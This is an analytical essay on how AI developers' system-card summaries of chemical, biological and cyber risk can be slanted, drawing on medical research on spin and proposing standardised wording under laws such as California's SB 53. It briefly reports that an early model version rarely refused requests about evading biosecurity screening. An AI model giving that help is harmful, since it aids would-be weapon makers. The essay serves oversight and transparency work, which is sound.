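Comparing a new model with an earlier one has become one of Anthropic's main arguments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded overall that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model. It made a similar case for Sonnet 5, which was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Anthropic also called Sonnet 5's help to would-be weapon makers "limited", while acknowledging uncertainty.

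This reasoning is sound when the new model really is weaker and the older one was properly tested. It also takes little work, which matters to a company that releases a model every few weeks. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risk, because stronger models had already fallen short of CB-2. It also disclosed that Haiku did better than two of those stronger models on one task, predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

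The argument is weaker when each model is slightly stronger than the last, because small increases can add up to a large one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's AI research skills as "comparable to or slightly stronger than" those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Opus 5.5's as "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1. Drug regulators face the same problem with non-inferiority trials, in which each new drug may be a little worse than the one before, until the latest is no better than placebo. An absolute measure, such as the 55.8% against 85%, guards against this.

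Rankings also have to be consistent. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic estimates that the model's ability to help develop new weapons is "similar to or below" that of Opus 5. The summary for Haiku 5.5 on the same page places Haiku "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable at this than Opus 5. This may just be loose wording, but the order matters because Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the narrower safeguards it had used for Opus 5.

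For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who try to use the model for difficult work and report where it fails. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and made scientific errors that non-specialists missed. Their feedback is more relevant than a multiple-choice score, but it comes from few people. Outside reviewers who agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2 noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

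### The short statement and the detail

The short statements in recent safety reports often match the more detailed results, but not always:

| Assessment | Short statement | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos 5.1, known weapons | "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" | "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold" |
| Anthropic on Opus 5.5, new weapons | "does not cross the threshold for novel weapons capabilities" | The model "struggled to generate genuinely new ideas" |
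| OpenAI on GPT-Rosalind-6, biology | High, not Critical | Above the High threshold on three of four tests |
| Google in 2025, cyberattacks | Uplift Level 1 not reached | Model crossed the early-warning threshold for that level |

The short version for Mythos 5.1 leaves out uncertainty, but the omission makes it more cautious. The statement about Opus 5.5 matches the detail. The four tests in the third row show that GPT-Rosalind-6 is at least High, but a model could pass all of them and still be Critical, so a reader needs separate evidence that it is below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this easier to check by listing the tests for High and for Critical biology under separate headings.

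The last row comes from the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Both statements can be true, since Google sets its early-warning thresholds to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. But reporting only "not reached" would omit the most useful fact, that the model was getting close.

Scores can also contain small errors. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected a biology score in the GPT-6 Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. The error had made Astra look slightly more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it was.

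### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Some critics suspect that companies do the opposite and overstate how dangerous their models are, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems also advertises its programming skills. OpenAI began its safety overview of GPT-6.2 by calling the two new models its most capable yet for cybersecurity, which is also a selling point.

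The incentive is real, but a high rating also leads to restrictions that can reduce sales. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that it has vetted, and Anthropic's broader safeguards on Opus 5.5 restrict some legitimate biology research as well as misuse. A company that only wanted publicity would do better to issue the warning without the restrictions. So a warning is more credible when the company gives up sales because of it.

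Independent tests are a better check. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including one without biological safeguards. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it found the model highly capable but saw no "distinct step change" from earlier ones. OpenAI had left the model's biology rating at High, so in this case it had not claimed more danger than SecureBio found. More worryingly, SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then fixed this problem.

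A cautious assumption can also become an exaggeration when other people repeat it. Anthropic treats several models as having reached CB-1 because it can't be sure that they haven't. A headline such as "Anthropic says Claude can help amateurs build weapons" would wrongly present that precaution as a finding.

### Nobody has counted

No published study appears to have used independent raters to count spin in system cards, so its prevalence is unknown. The Future of Life Institute compares what developers disclose and in how much detail, but doesn't assess whether their conclusions follow from the results. Righetti examined only one card, and Stein-Perlman described his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked. Their critiques show that unsupported claims occur, but not how often.

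Such a count would also be harder than in medicine. Researchers who rate trial abstracts usually exclude trials without a clear primary endpoint, because they can't judge whether the conclusion matches the result. Excluding every system card without a stated threshold would probably leave out many of the worst cases. A few companies also write most of the cards, often reusing the same sentences from one model to the next, so fifty cards would provide much less independent evidence than fifty trials.

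## Which remedies against spin in medicine have worked?

No randomised trial appears to have shown that any remedy reduces spin in abstracts. Checklists have made abstracts more complete, and press offices have become more cautious, partly of their own accord. Formats that replace adjectives with numbers have improved readers' understanding the most.

### Reporting checklists

*CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) extended the CONSORT checklist to abstracts. Under the extension, an abstract should report the primary endpoint result for each group, the size of the effect and its precision, and the important harms. A compliant author could still write that the heart failure drug showed "a strong trend toward significance", but readers would have seen the confidence interval a sentence or two earlier.

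Abstracts have improved slightly since then. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* scored abstracts from before and after the extension on an 18-point scale, and the average rose from 6.9 to 8.2. After the extension, abstracts scored about the same in journals that endorsed the checklist (45.9% of the maximum) as in journals that did not (45.4%). Either the checklist influenced authors everywhere or something else improved abstracts at the same time. *Abstracts reporting of HIV/AIDS randomized controlled trials* found that reporting of some items improved, including outcomes and funding, while reporting of others stayed the same or got worse.

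An interrupted time series is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because it accounts for any trend already under way. *Reporting of critical care trial abstracts* cites one by Hopewell and colleagues, which suggested that abstracts in major general medical journals improved when editors put the checklist into practice. None of the four critical care journals that the paper itself examined had endorsed the checklist. These journals allowed 250 to 350 words, and the checklist's developers think 250 to 300 is enough, so lack of space is a poor reason for not following it.

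The evidence for the main CONSORT checklist, which covers the whole article, has a similar weakness. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* cites a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed the checklist reported 25 of 27 items more completely than other journals did. The statement acknowledges that this can't prove the checklist caused the difference. Journals that endorse checklists may also have better editors or attract more careful authors.

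All of these studies measured whether information was present, but an abstract can contain every item on the list and still end with a slanted conclusion. The evidence on spin itself is less encouraging. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* examined 51 abstracts of failed trials, published years after the 2008 extension, and found spin in 78.4%. It reports no significant relation between spin and year of publication, although 51 abstracts are too few to reveal a gradual change. It cites rates of 62% to 85% for other branches of dentistry. In psychiatry, Perlis used a language model and found that spin became less common between 2013 and 2023, but nobody has shown that checklists were the reason.

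More complete abstracts may still protect readers from spin. In the Japanese experiment, every abstract stated the primary result, and overstated conclusions had no detectable effect on how physicians rated the treatment.

The 2025 version of CONSORT addresses some techniques of spin more directly. Authors now have to report any outcomes or analyses they did not plan in advance, with the reason, and define which patients each analysis includes. The investigators in the heart failure trial would therefore have to disclose that they chose the under-65 subgroup after seeing the data, and that their per-protocol analysis left out 40 patients. But these disclosures belong in the body of the article, and the main checklist requires only that the abstract be a structured summary of the design, methods, results and conclusions. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*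 argues that reporting guidelines need to address spin and its subtypes explicitly. No published study appears to have tested whether the 2025 version reduces spin.

### Requests to authors and reviewers

Editors can also ask authors to remove spin. Mona Ghannad and colleagues tested this in a randomised field trial with the BMJ publishing group, which Ghannad (2021) describes in *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research*. Half of the authors invited to revise their manuscripts received short instructions on removing spin from the abstract's conclusion, in addition to the usual reviewers' comments.

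In the group that received the instructions, 31 of 54 revised abstracts (57%) had spin, compared with 34 of 54 (63%) in the other group. The rate was 6 percentage points lower with the instructions, with a confidence interval from 24 points lower to 13 points higher. Authors who received the instructions changed the wording of their conclusions somewhat more often (63% against 48%), but many of the changes evidently left the spin in place.

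A notice in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* called the trial *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*. That slightly overstates the result. With 54 abstracts in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 63% to about 36% in the share of abstracts with spin, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of more than a third. The wording in the trial report's title, that the intervention "showed no significant effect", is more accurate. A request that takes an editor a few lines of text would be worth making even if it removed spin from only one abstract in ten, and the trial was too small to show whether it does.

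Two trials of reminders to peer reviewers were more informative. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items*, Speich, Mann and colleagues had journals email reviewers a request to check ten important and often badly reported items. One trial covered protocols and the other covered reports of results, and neither reviewers nor authors knew the purpose. In the 243 reports of results that were published, authors adequately reported 67.4% of the ten items when reviewers had received the reminder and 65.9% when they had not. The difference was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from -3.8 to 6.9. Even a gain of 6.9 points would be less than one extra item per article, so the trial comes close to showing that the emails don't work. The result for protocols was similar, with a difference of 0.5 points and an upper limit of 6.3.

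Relying on peer reviewers to catch spin may be a mistake. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusion in nearly 80% of the reports. In 15% of cases, reviewers asked authors to add spin. But authors completely deleted 82 of the 123 examples that reviewers pointed out. Authors may respond better to objections to particular sentences than to general advice, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

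Editing as a whole seems to improve abstracts. HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025) describes a comparison of 496 trial abstracts submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the versions that journals published. Researchers judged that 59% had improved in at least one respect, and the conclusion changed most often. The share of abstracts that improved was 72% in five leading general journals and 48% elsewhere. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of editors from changes that authors would have made anyway, and it did not measure spin itself.

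Software might one day point out spin to authors before they submit. In *Assisted authoring for avoiding inadequate claims in scientific reporting*, Koroleva (2020) developed programs for this purpose, which extract a trial's declared and reported outcomes and compare them. Authors would still have to agree to remove the spin.

### Press offices

Cautious press releases might reduce exaggeration in the news, but press officers fear that journalists will ignore them. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested both ideas with nine UK press offices, which sent in 312 releases about health research shortly before issuing them.

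The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. In the first, they suggested changing the headline and main claims to match the type of study, such as replacing "increases" with "may increase" if the evidence was only a correlation. In the second, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press officers could refuse the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each release was in.

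Comparing the groups as randomised gave small differences:

| Outcome in the news | With the relevant suggestion | Without it | 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Story had a statement about causality | 15% | 10% | 0.9 to 2.6 |

Only the result for headlines was significant, and it came from the releases that received both suggestions. In that group, 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that received only the suggestion about claims.

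The comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press officers accepted 60% of the suggested changes to main claims and 41% of those to headlines, and many drafts were already cautious. As a result, 91% of the final releases about observational studies had suitably cautious main claims with the intervention, compared with 82% without it.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared stories by the wording of the published release. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it did not. Statements about causality appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in fewer than 1% when it did not. These differences are much larger than those between the randomised groups, but like a per-protocol analysis, this comparison does not keep the groups as randomised. Press officers who accept caveats may differ from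 those who refuse them, and so may the studies they publicise. It is still plausible that the release's wording directly affected the stories, since journalists work from the release and almost never included a statement about causality when the release had none.

Caution did not noticeably reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had suggested changes to the claims. Adams and colleagues conclude that caveats are unlikely to harm news interest. They may well be right, but the confidence interval is compatible with coverage falling from 55% to about 46%, so a press officer worried about losing coverage could reasonably want a larger trial.

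The most encouraging change came before the trial's intervention. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the offices' releases about observational studies carried an explicit caveat about causality. By the time of the trial, more than 30% of the drafts did. This is consistent with the fall in causal overstatement that followed the first study of exaggeration in university releases. The offices that volunteered may have been improving already, so their progress doesn't show what other offices would do.

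The matching rule also covers only one kind of exaggeration. It allows a strong causal claim for any experiment, whatever the result. For the heart failure trial, the rule would allow "The drug cuts hospital admissions" because patients were randomly assigned, even though the trial missed its primary endpoint.

### Registration of the primary endpoint

If investigators register their primary endpoint before they have results, readers can later check whether the abstract reports it. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, requires registration for many trials of drugs and devices. The sponsor or lead investigator must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must also submit the full protocol and analysis plan with the results, normally within a year of collecting the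 last data on the primary endpoint.

Registration does not stop authors from writing spin. All 66 of the failed allergy and immunology trials that Hamdan and colleagues examined were registered, yet 53% of their abstracts had spin. Registration works only when someone compares the paper with the registered plan, so Pannuti and colleagues recommend that their journal's reviewers check each manuscript against its protocol. Most people who read an abstract between appointments won't do that. Registration also does little to prevent loaded wording, since an author can report the correct endpoint with a p-value of 0.06 and still call the result promising.

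### Leaving out the narrative

The US health department decided not to ask sponsors for written summaries of their trials. Under a 2007 law, the department had to require two summaries of each trial for the public database ClinicalTrials.gov, one technical and one in plain language for patients, but only if it first determined that such summaries could be included "without being misleading or promotional". The department took this to mean that sponsors would have to be able to produce fair summaries consistently.

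In 2014, after reviewing the research and consulting an FDA advisory committee on risk communication, the department proposed to defer the decision. It doubted that a short account of a single trial could give patients or doctors enough context, and it saw no obvious way to summarise a trial with many outcomes and adverse events without being selective. It then asked the public how to keep summaries accurate and free of promotion.

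Supporters replied that patients would struggle with technical results and that a plain-language summary would help them. Others doubted that sponsors could write about their own trials fairly. Some suggested templates, peer review or independent medical writers, but according to the department, no one proposed a way to find out whether summaries could be consistently fair. In the 2016 rule, the department declined "at this time" to require summaries, citing the lack of evidence and the danger that companies would use them to promote products for unapproved uses.

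The rule requires tables instead. Sponsors must report the results for every primary and secondary outcome they specified in advance, with any appropriate statistical tests. They must also list all serious adverse events, deaths from any cause, and other adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients in any group. Some companies had asked to submit only the primary and a few key secondary outcomes before a product was approved, but the department refused because selective reporting could skew the record. Under the current regulations (eCFR, 2016), the information must not be "false or misleading in any particular".

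A sponsor cannot write "a strong trend" or "well tolerated" in a table of results, which removes one source of spin. But a table does not make the results easy to understand, and the sponsor can still describe them however it likes in a press release, short of fraud like that in the InterMune case. Officials check submissions for apparent errors and inconsistencies but do not verify that the results are scientifically valid. The department accepts the trial's consent form as a partial substitute for a summary. The form explains the study in lay language, but it was written before there were any results.

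The European Union, by contrast, requires sponsors to provide lay summaries and relies on guidance to keep the language neutral and free of promotion. Patients therefore get summaries they may be able to understand. But without ratings of these summaries for spin, we don't know whether the guidance works or the US department's pessimism was justified.

The department also said it would keep exploring ways to automate summaries. Language models have since made that much easier, but those that Yun and colleagues tested carried spin from abstracts into their lay summaries. A program that summarized the tables instead would at least not copy spin from an abstract's conclusion.

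### Fixed wording

Another approach keeps the sentence but takes the choice of words away from the author. GRADE, a system that many guideline groups and Cochrane use to rate how certain evidence is, has standard statements that depend on two judgements. Reviewers first decide whether the effect is large enough to matter. They then rate their certainty, which starts high for randomised trials and falls for specified faults, such as bias or a wide confidence interval. Applied to a drug and hospital admissions, the statements look roughly like this:

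| Certainty | If the effect is worthwhile | If the effect is trivial |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces admissions | The drug makes little or no difference to admissions |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces admissions | The drug probably makes little or no difference |
| Low | The drug may reduce admissions | The drug may make little or no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

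Reviewers would probably lower their certainty in the heart failure result by one or two levels, because the interval runs from a large benefit to a slight harm. They would then conclude that the drug "probably reduces" or "may reduce" admissions. An author who wanted to write "reduces" would have to defend a higher rating. That rating would still be a judgement, but readers could see the reasons for it and challenge them.

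The words in the right-hand column need the most care. If a small trial's estimate happens to be near zero, reviewers could write that the drug "may make little or no difference", and many readers would find that reassuring. If the confidence interval also includes important benefit or harm, "the evidence is very uncertain" would often be safer.

Nancy Santesso and colleagues tested a new format for Cochrane's plain-language summaries that combined standard statements, using words such as "probably" and "may", with a table of numbers. In their randomised trial, published in 2015, 53% of people who read the new format understood the benefits, the harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18% of those who read the old one. Because the whole format changed at once, the trial can't show how much the standard statements contributed.

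The drug facts box, developed by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, is a one-page table that describes a drug's effects mainly in numbers rather than words. It shows how many people had each benefit and harm on the drug and on the comparison treatment. For the heart failure drug, it would show that 14 in 100 patients on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 21 in 100 on placebo, with the rates of serious bleeding listed below.

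Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch reported two randomised trials of the drug facts box in 2009. The box replaced the page of small print that accompanies American drug advertisements. In one trial, 72% of people who saw the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of those who saw the usual text, most of whom overestimated the benefit. In the other, participants chose between two heartburn drugs, and 68% of those with the box picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those without it. The choices were hypothetical and the small print was a weak comparison, but the differences were far larger than any achieved with the checklists or editorial requests.

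The FDA's experience with food labels suggests that prescribing a sentence may not be enough on its own. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not ban weakly supported health claims without considering whether a disclaimer would correct them. The FDA then began to specify wording for such claims. In its sentence about tomatoes and prostate cancer, the agency first states that very limited and preliminary research suggests a benefit, and then that it finds little scientific evidence for the claim.

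The wording is accurate, but in consumer tests in the mid-2000s, many people who saw only sentences like it could not rank the claims by the strength of the evidence behind them. Adding a letter grade made the order clearer, but some people thought the grade was for the quality or safety of the food.

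## What wording could be required of AI risk summaries?

Lawmakers could require developers to state the largest uplift that their tests did not rule out, and let them write "no meaningful uplift" only if that figure is below a margin set in advance. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require this. Large developers have to summarise their risk assessments, but they can choose the wording.

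### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on such summaries, but only California's, SB 53, is in force. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They must also summarise the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and can do all this in a system card.

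In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does not standardise the summaries. A developer can decide which result comes first, whether to give a confidence interval, and whether to call an uplift "mild" or "limited". The law encourages but does not require disclosures that match the industry's best practices.

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, which could cover spin. The law exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. The state would have less to prove than the prosecutors in the InterMune case, who had to show an intent to deceive. But a developer could defend a phrase like "at most a mild uplift" as reasonable by pointing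 out that many medical researchers describe nonsignificant results just as loosely.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban on misleading statements applies to every company the law covers, but the penalty clause refers only to the large ones. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to add the good-faith exception and reduce the maximum penalty from $10 million.

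The ban could also discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all, as a reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued. Large developers would still have to publish the summaries in their system cards, but they could make those summaries shorter, and their staff could avoid the subject in interviews.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the act's transparency reports as identical to California's. The act also bans misleading claims, except reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Unlike in California, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and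 the text published by the New York State Senate has a section on rulemaking authority. Depending on how far that authority extends, officials might be able to prescribe a format for the summaries without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires similar summaries, and large developers will also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has rules on publishing the audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). An auditor can establish whether a developer ran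 the tests it promised, but without a standard for the wording, the auditor has little basis for objecting to a slanted summary of those tests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more demanding about content. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose the most serious risks, signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They publish only a summary of the report, in wording they choose, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

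No regulator appears to have penalised a developer over the wording of a risk summary under any of these rules, and New York and Illinois could not have done so yet.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed standard for system cards in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard lists 28 items that a developer should report about its benchmark tests for chemical and biological risk. They based the list partly on the checklist that Righetti had used to examine the o1-preview report, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

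| Group | Items | What a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test is meant to measure; the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against it; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how experts made and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
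| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score; its uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored, and what time and resources they had; or why there was no such group, and what to compare the score with instead |
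| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; the results that would have changed it; a forecast for the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

No single test needs all 28 items. For example, three of the grading items apply only to human graders and three only to automated graders, and a multiple-choice test needs none of these six.

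Each item earns one point if the report contains all or most of the required information, half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts. A developer that uses a published benchmark but leaves out the experts' scores gets no credit for them, even if anyone could look them up.

Several of the items McCaslin and colleagues propose would expose techniques familiar from medicine. A developer gets full credit for its score thresholds only if it states whether it set them before or after running the test, much as a trial's registration shows whether investigators named the primary endpoint in advance. They also want developers to report results from alternative test conditions, partly to discourage reporting only the most convenient results.

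### The audit of three reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers rated each item independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also sent their ratings to the companies for comment.

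They counted 23 items rather than 28, apparently because they merged items that are alternatives to each other. Of the 23, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 16 were at least partly met by at least one, and 7 were not met by any. The results for individual tests were worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

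Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but not the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the intervals. Each company could therefore improve its reports by adding the figures it left out, as the others already do.

Two of the omissions could have changed a reader's conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.)

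OpenAI used an easier version of the same virology test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later tested both models on the harder version, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI may not have chosen the easier version to hide progress.

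None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the combined results would raise or lower its rating of the model.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They accept that other raters could reasonably disagree with some ratings. The three reports also date from several model generations ago. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and newer reports may meet more of the items.

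### Why a complete report can have a slanted headline

STREAM measures whether a developer has reported enough for outsiders to judge its conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is right. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests or risk assessment are badly flawed.

Their sample text, written as an example of good reporting, could still lead to a slanted headline. In it, an imaginary developer rates its model "Medium Risk" but discloses that three of the eight members of its core safety team disagreed significantly, and that an outside panel supported the rating by only two votes to one. The developer also expects improvements within three or four months that would probably move the model to a higher risk category. A press release that read "Our tests place the model at medium risk" would match the report's conclusion but omit all of this.

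Medical checklists have the same limitation. Complete figures seem to help most when they are next to the claim, as in the Japanese experiment. A wording rule should therefore cover the short summary itself, including versions in press releases or launch announcements.

### A draft statement

A required statement about an uplift study could have seven parts:

1. The model version and the safeguards active during the test.
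2. The deciding test and the margin for meaningful uplift, with the date on which the developer registered them. The test corresponds to a trial's primary endpoint, and the margin to a non-inferiority margin.
3. The results for both groups, as counts.
4. The largest uplift not excluded, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.
5. What nobody tested.
6. Who made the judgement, and how many of them disagreed.
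7. What result would have changed the conclusion.

The confidence interval would then determine which conclusion the developer could write, as certainty ratings do for GRADE's standard sentences:

| Confidence interval for the uplift | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the margin | "No meaningful uplift" |
| Includes both zero and the margin | "This test cannot tell whether the model gives meaningful uplift" |
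| Includes the margin but is entirely above zero | "The model helped, and the uplift may be meaningful" |
| Entirely above the margin | "Meaningful uplift" |

The example below shows how the statement might look for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. No regulator has proposed this wording, and the 5-point margin is invented.

> The study tested leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The deciding test was whether people with little laboratory experience could complete three core tasks within eight weeks. This test was registered in advance, but the margin for meaningful uplift, 5 more successes per 100 people, was not. Of the 77 people who used models and the internet, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 who used the internet alone. The results do not exclude an uplift of up to about 7 more successes per 100 people, so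 this test cannot tell whether the models give novices meaningful uplift in laboratory work. An upper limit below 5 would have supported "no meaningful uplift", and a lower limit above zero would have shown that the models helped. The study did not test dangerous materials, people with laboratory training, planning an attack or newer models. (Names and employers) judged the results, and (number) of them disagreed with the conclusion.

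This wording rules out both slanted versions of the result, "no effect" and "a clear trend toward uplift", and is short enough for a press release.

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. If the developer had chosen 10 points, it could have reported "no meaningful uplift" from the same data, but even a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would then not have counted as meaningful. In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the imaginary developer treats an uplift of 30 points as one of five warning signs. A developer should therefore have to register its margin before seeing the data or, better still, a government institute should set it.

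The phrase would also be expensive to earn. If models truly made no difference and a proportion *p* of people succeeded in both groups, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of excluding an uplift of *M* would be about:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *M*²

With *p* at 0.066 and *M* at 0.05, that is about 390 people per group, five times as many as in the laboratory trial. No developer will run a study of that size for every release. In most statements, developers would therefore have to say that the test was inconclusive or that they had not measured uplift at all. This would describe the evidence accurately and give developers a commercial reason, which they now lack, to pay for larger studies.

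### Tests chosen to reassure

A developer could follow every rule about wording and still choose a test that is bound to produce a reassuring result. Suppose it gave a task to 77 novices with a model and 76 without one, and the task was so hard that nobody in either group succeeded. The upper confidence limit for the uplift would be about 4.8 percentage points, just inside the 5-point margin. The developer could then write "no meaningful uplift", although the study would have shown only that the task was too hard for novices even with the model's help.

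One remedy is to also require a relative margin, such as a doubling of the success rate. A study in which nobody succeeds can't exclude a doubling, so it would fail this requirement. At the success rate in the laboratory trial, a developer would need about 460 people per group to have a good chance of excluding a doubling. Another remedy is to require evidence that the test can detect success, for instance by showing that people with some training usually pass it.

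These rules would prevent the crudest choices, but a developer could still test laboratory skills when the model's real contribution is to planning. Critics could cite the statement's list of what nobody tested, but the developer would write that list too. No wording can solve this problem, so someone other than the developer has to choose the tests, or at least approve them.

### Boilerplate and hazardous detail

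Lawyers would soon settle on standard text for a required statement. This would do little harm where the statement must give names and numbers, because those change with each model. McCaslin and colleagues similarly tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer made a test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently checked the answer key.

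The list of what nobody tested is the part most likely to become boilerplate. A regulator could require developers to mark changes since the previous statement, which would at least draw attention to new gaps. But a long standard list of every conceivable limitation would be accurate and nearly useless, and a rule against it would be hard to write. Readers may also misunderstand standard wording, as people did with the FDA's sentences on food labels, so a regulator should test the statement on readers before requiring it.

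Another objection is that the details could help an attacker. The draft mostly avoids this by giving success rates rather than methods. Where more detail is needed, McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous information from the public report if it shares that information with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it publicly. California's law also allows redactions, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

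Publishing a result can sometimes be dangerous. If a summary states that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 40%, a would-be attacker could learn which model to use. The developer could delay publication until it had safeguards in place. Delay doesn't help if anyone can download the model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. The result is then a reason to withhold the model, and releasing the model while hiding the result would be the worst option.

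### When judgement decides

Many threshold decisions don't depend on an uplift study. Anthropic's conclusions about new weapons, for example, depend largely on the opinions of a few experts. A form that requires numbers could make such a judgement look more precise than it is. It could also lead developers to focus on whatever is easy to count.

The best answer is to let the developer name expert judgement as the deciding evidence, but require it to disclose how that judgement was made. The statement would begin with "Uplift not measured" and give the number of experts, their fields, how long they used the model, how many disagreed, and who made the final decision. The developer could not write "no meaningful uplift", because it would have no interval to compare with the margin. It could write that "seven of nine experts judged the model to be below the threshold", which is informative and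 doesn't imply that uplift was measured.

Developers may also find it hard to specify in advance what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues accept that companies can have good reasons for weighing all the evidence together. They suggest that a company register an indicative set of results that would point to a substantially higher risk. The company would not be bound by that set, but it would have to explain any later departure from it.

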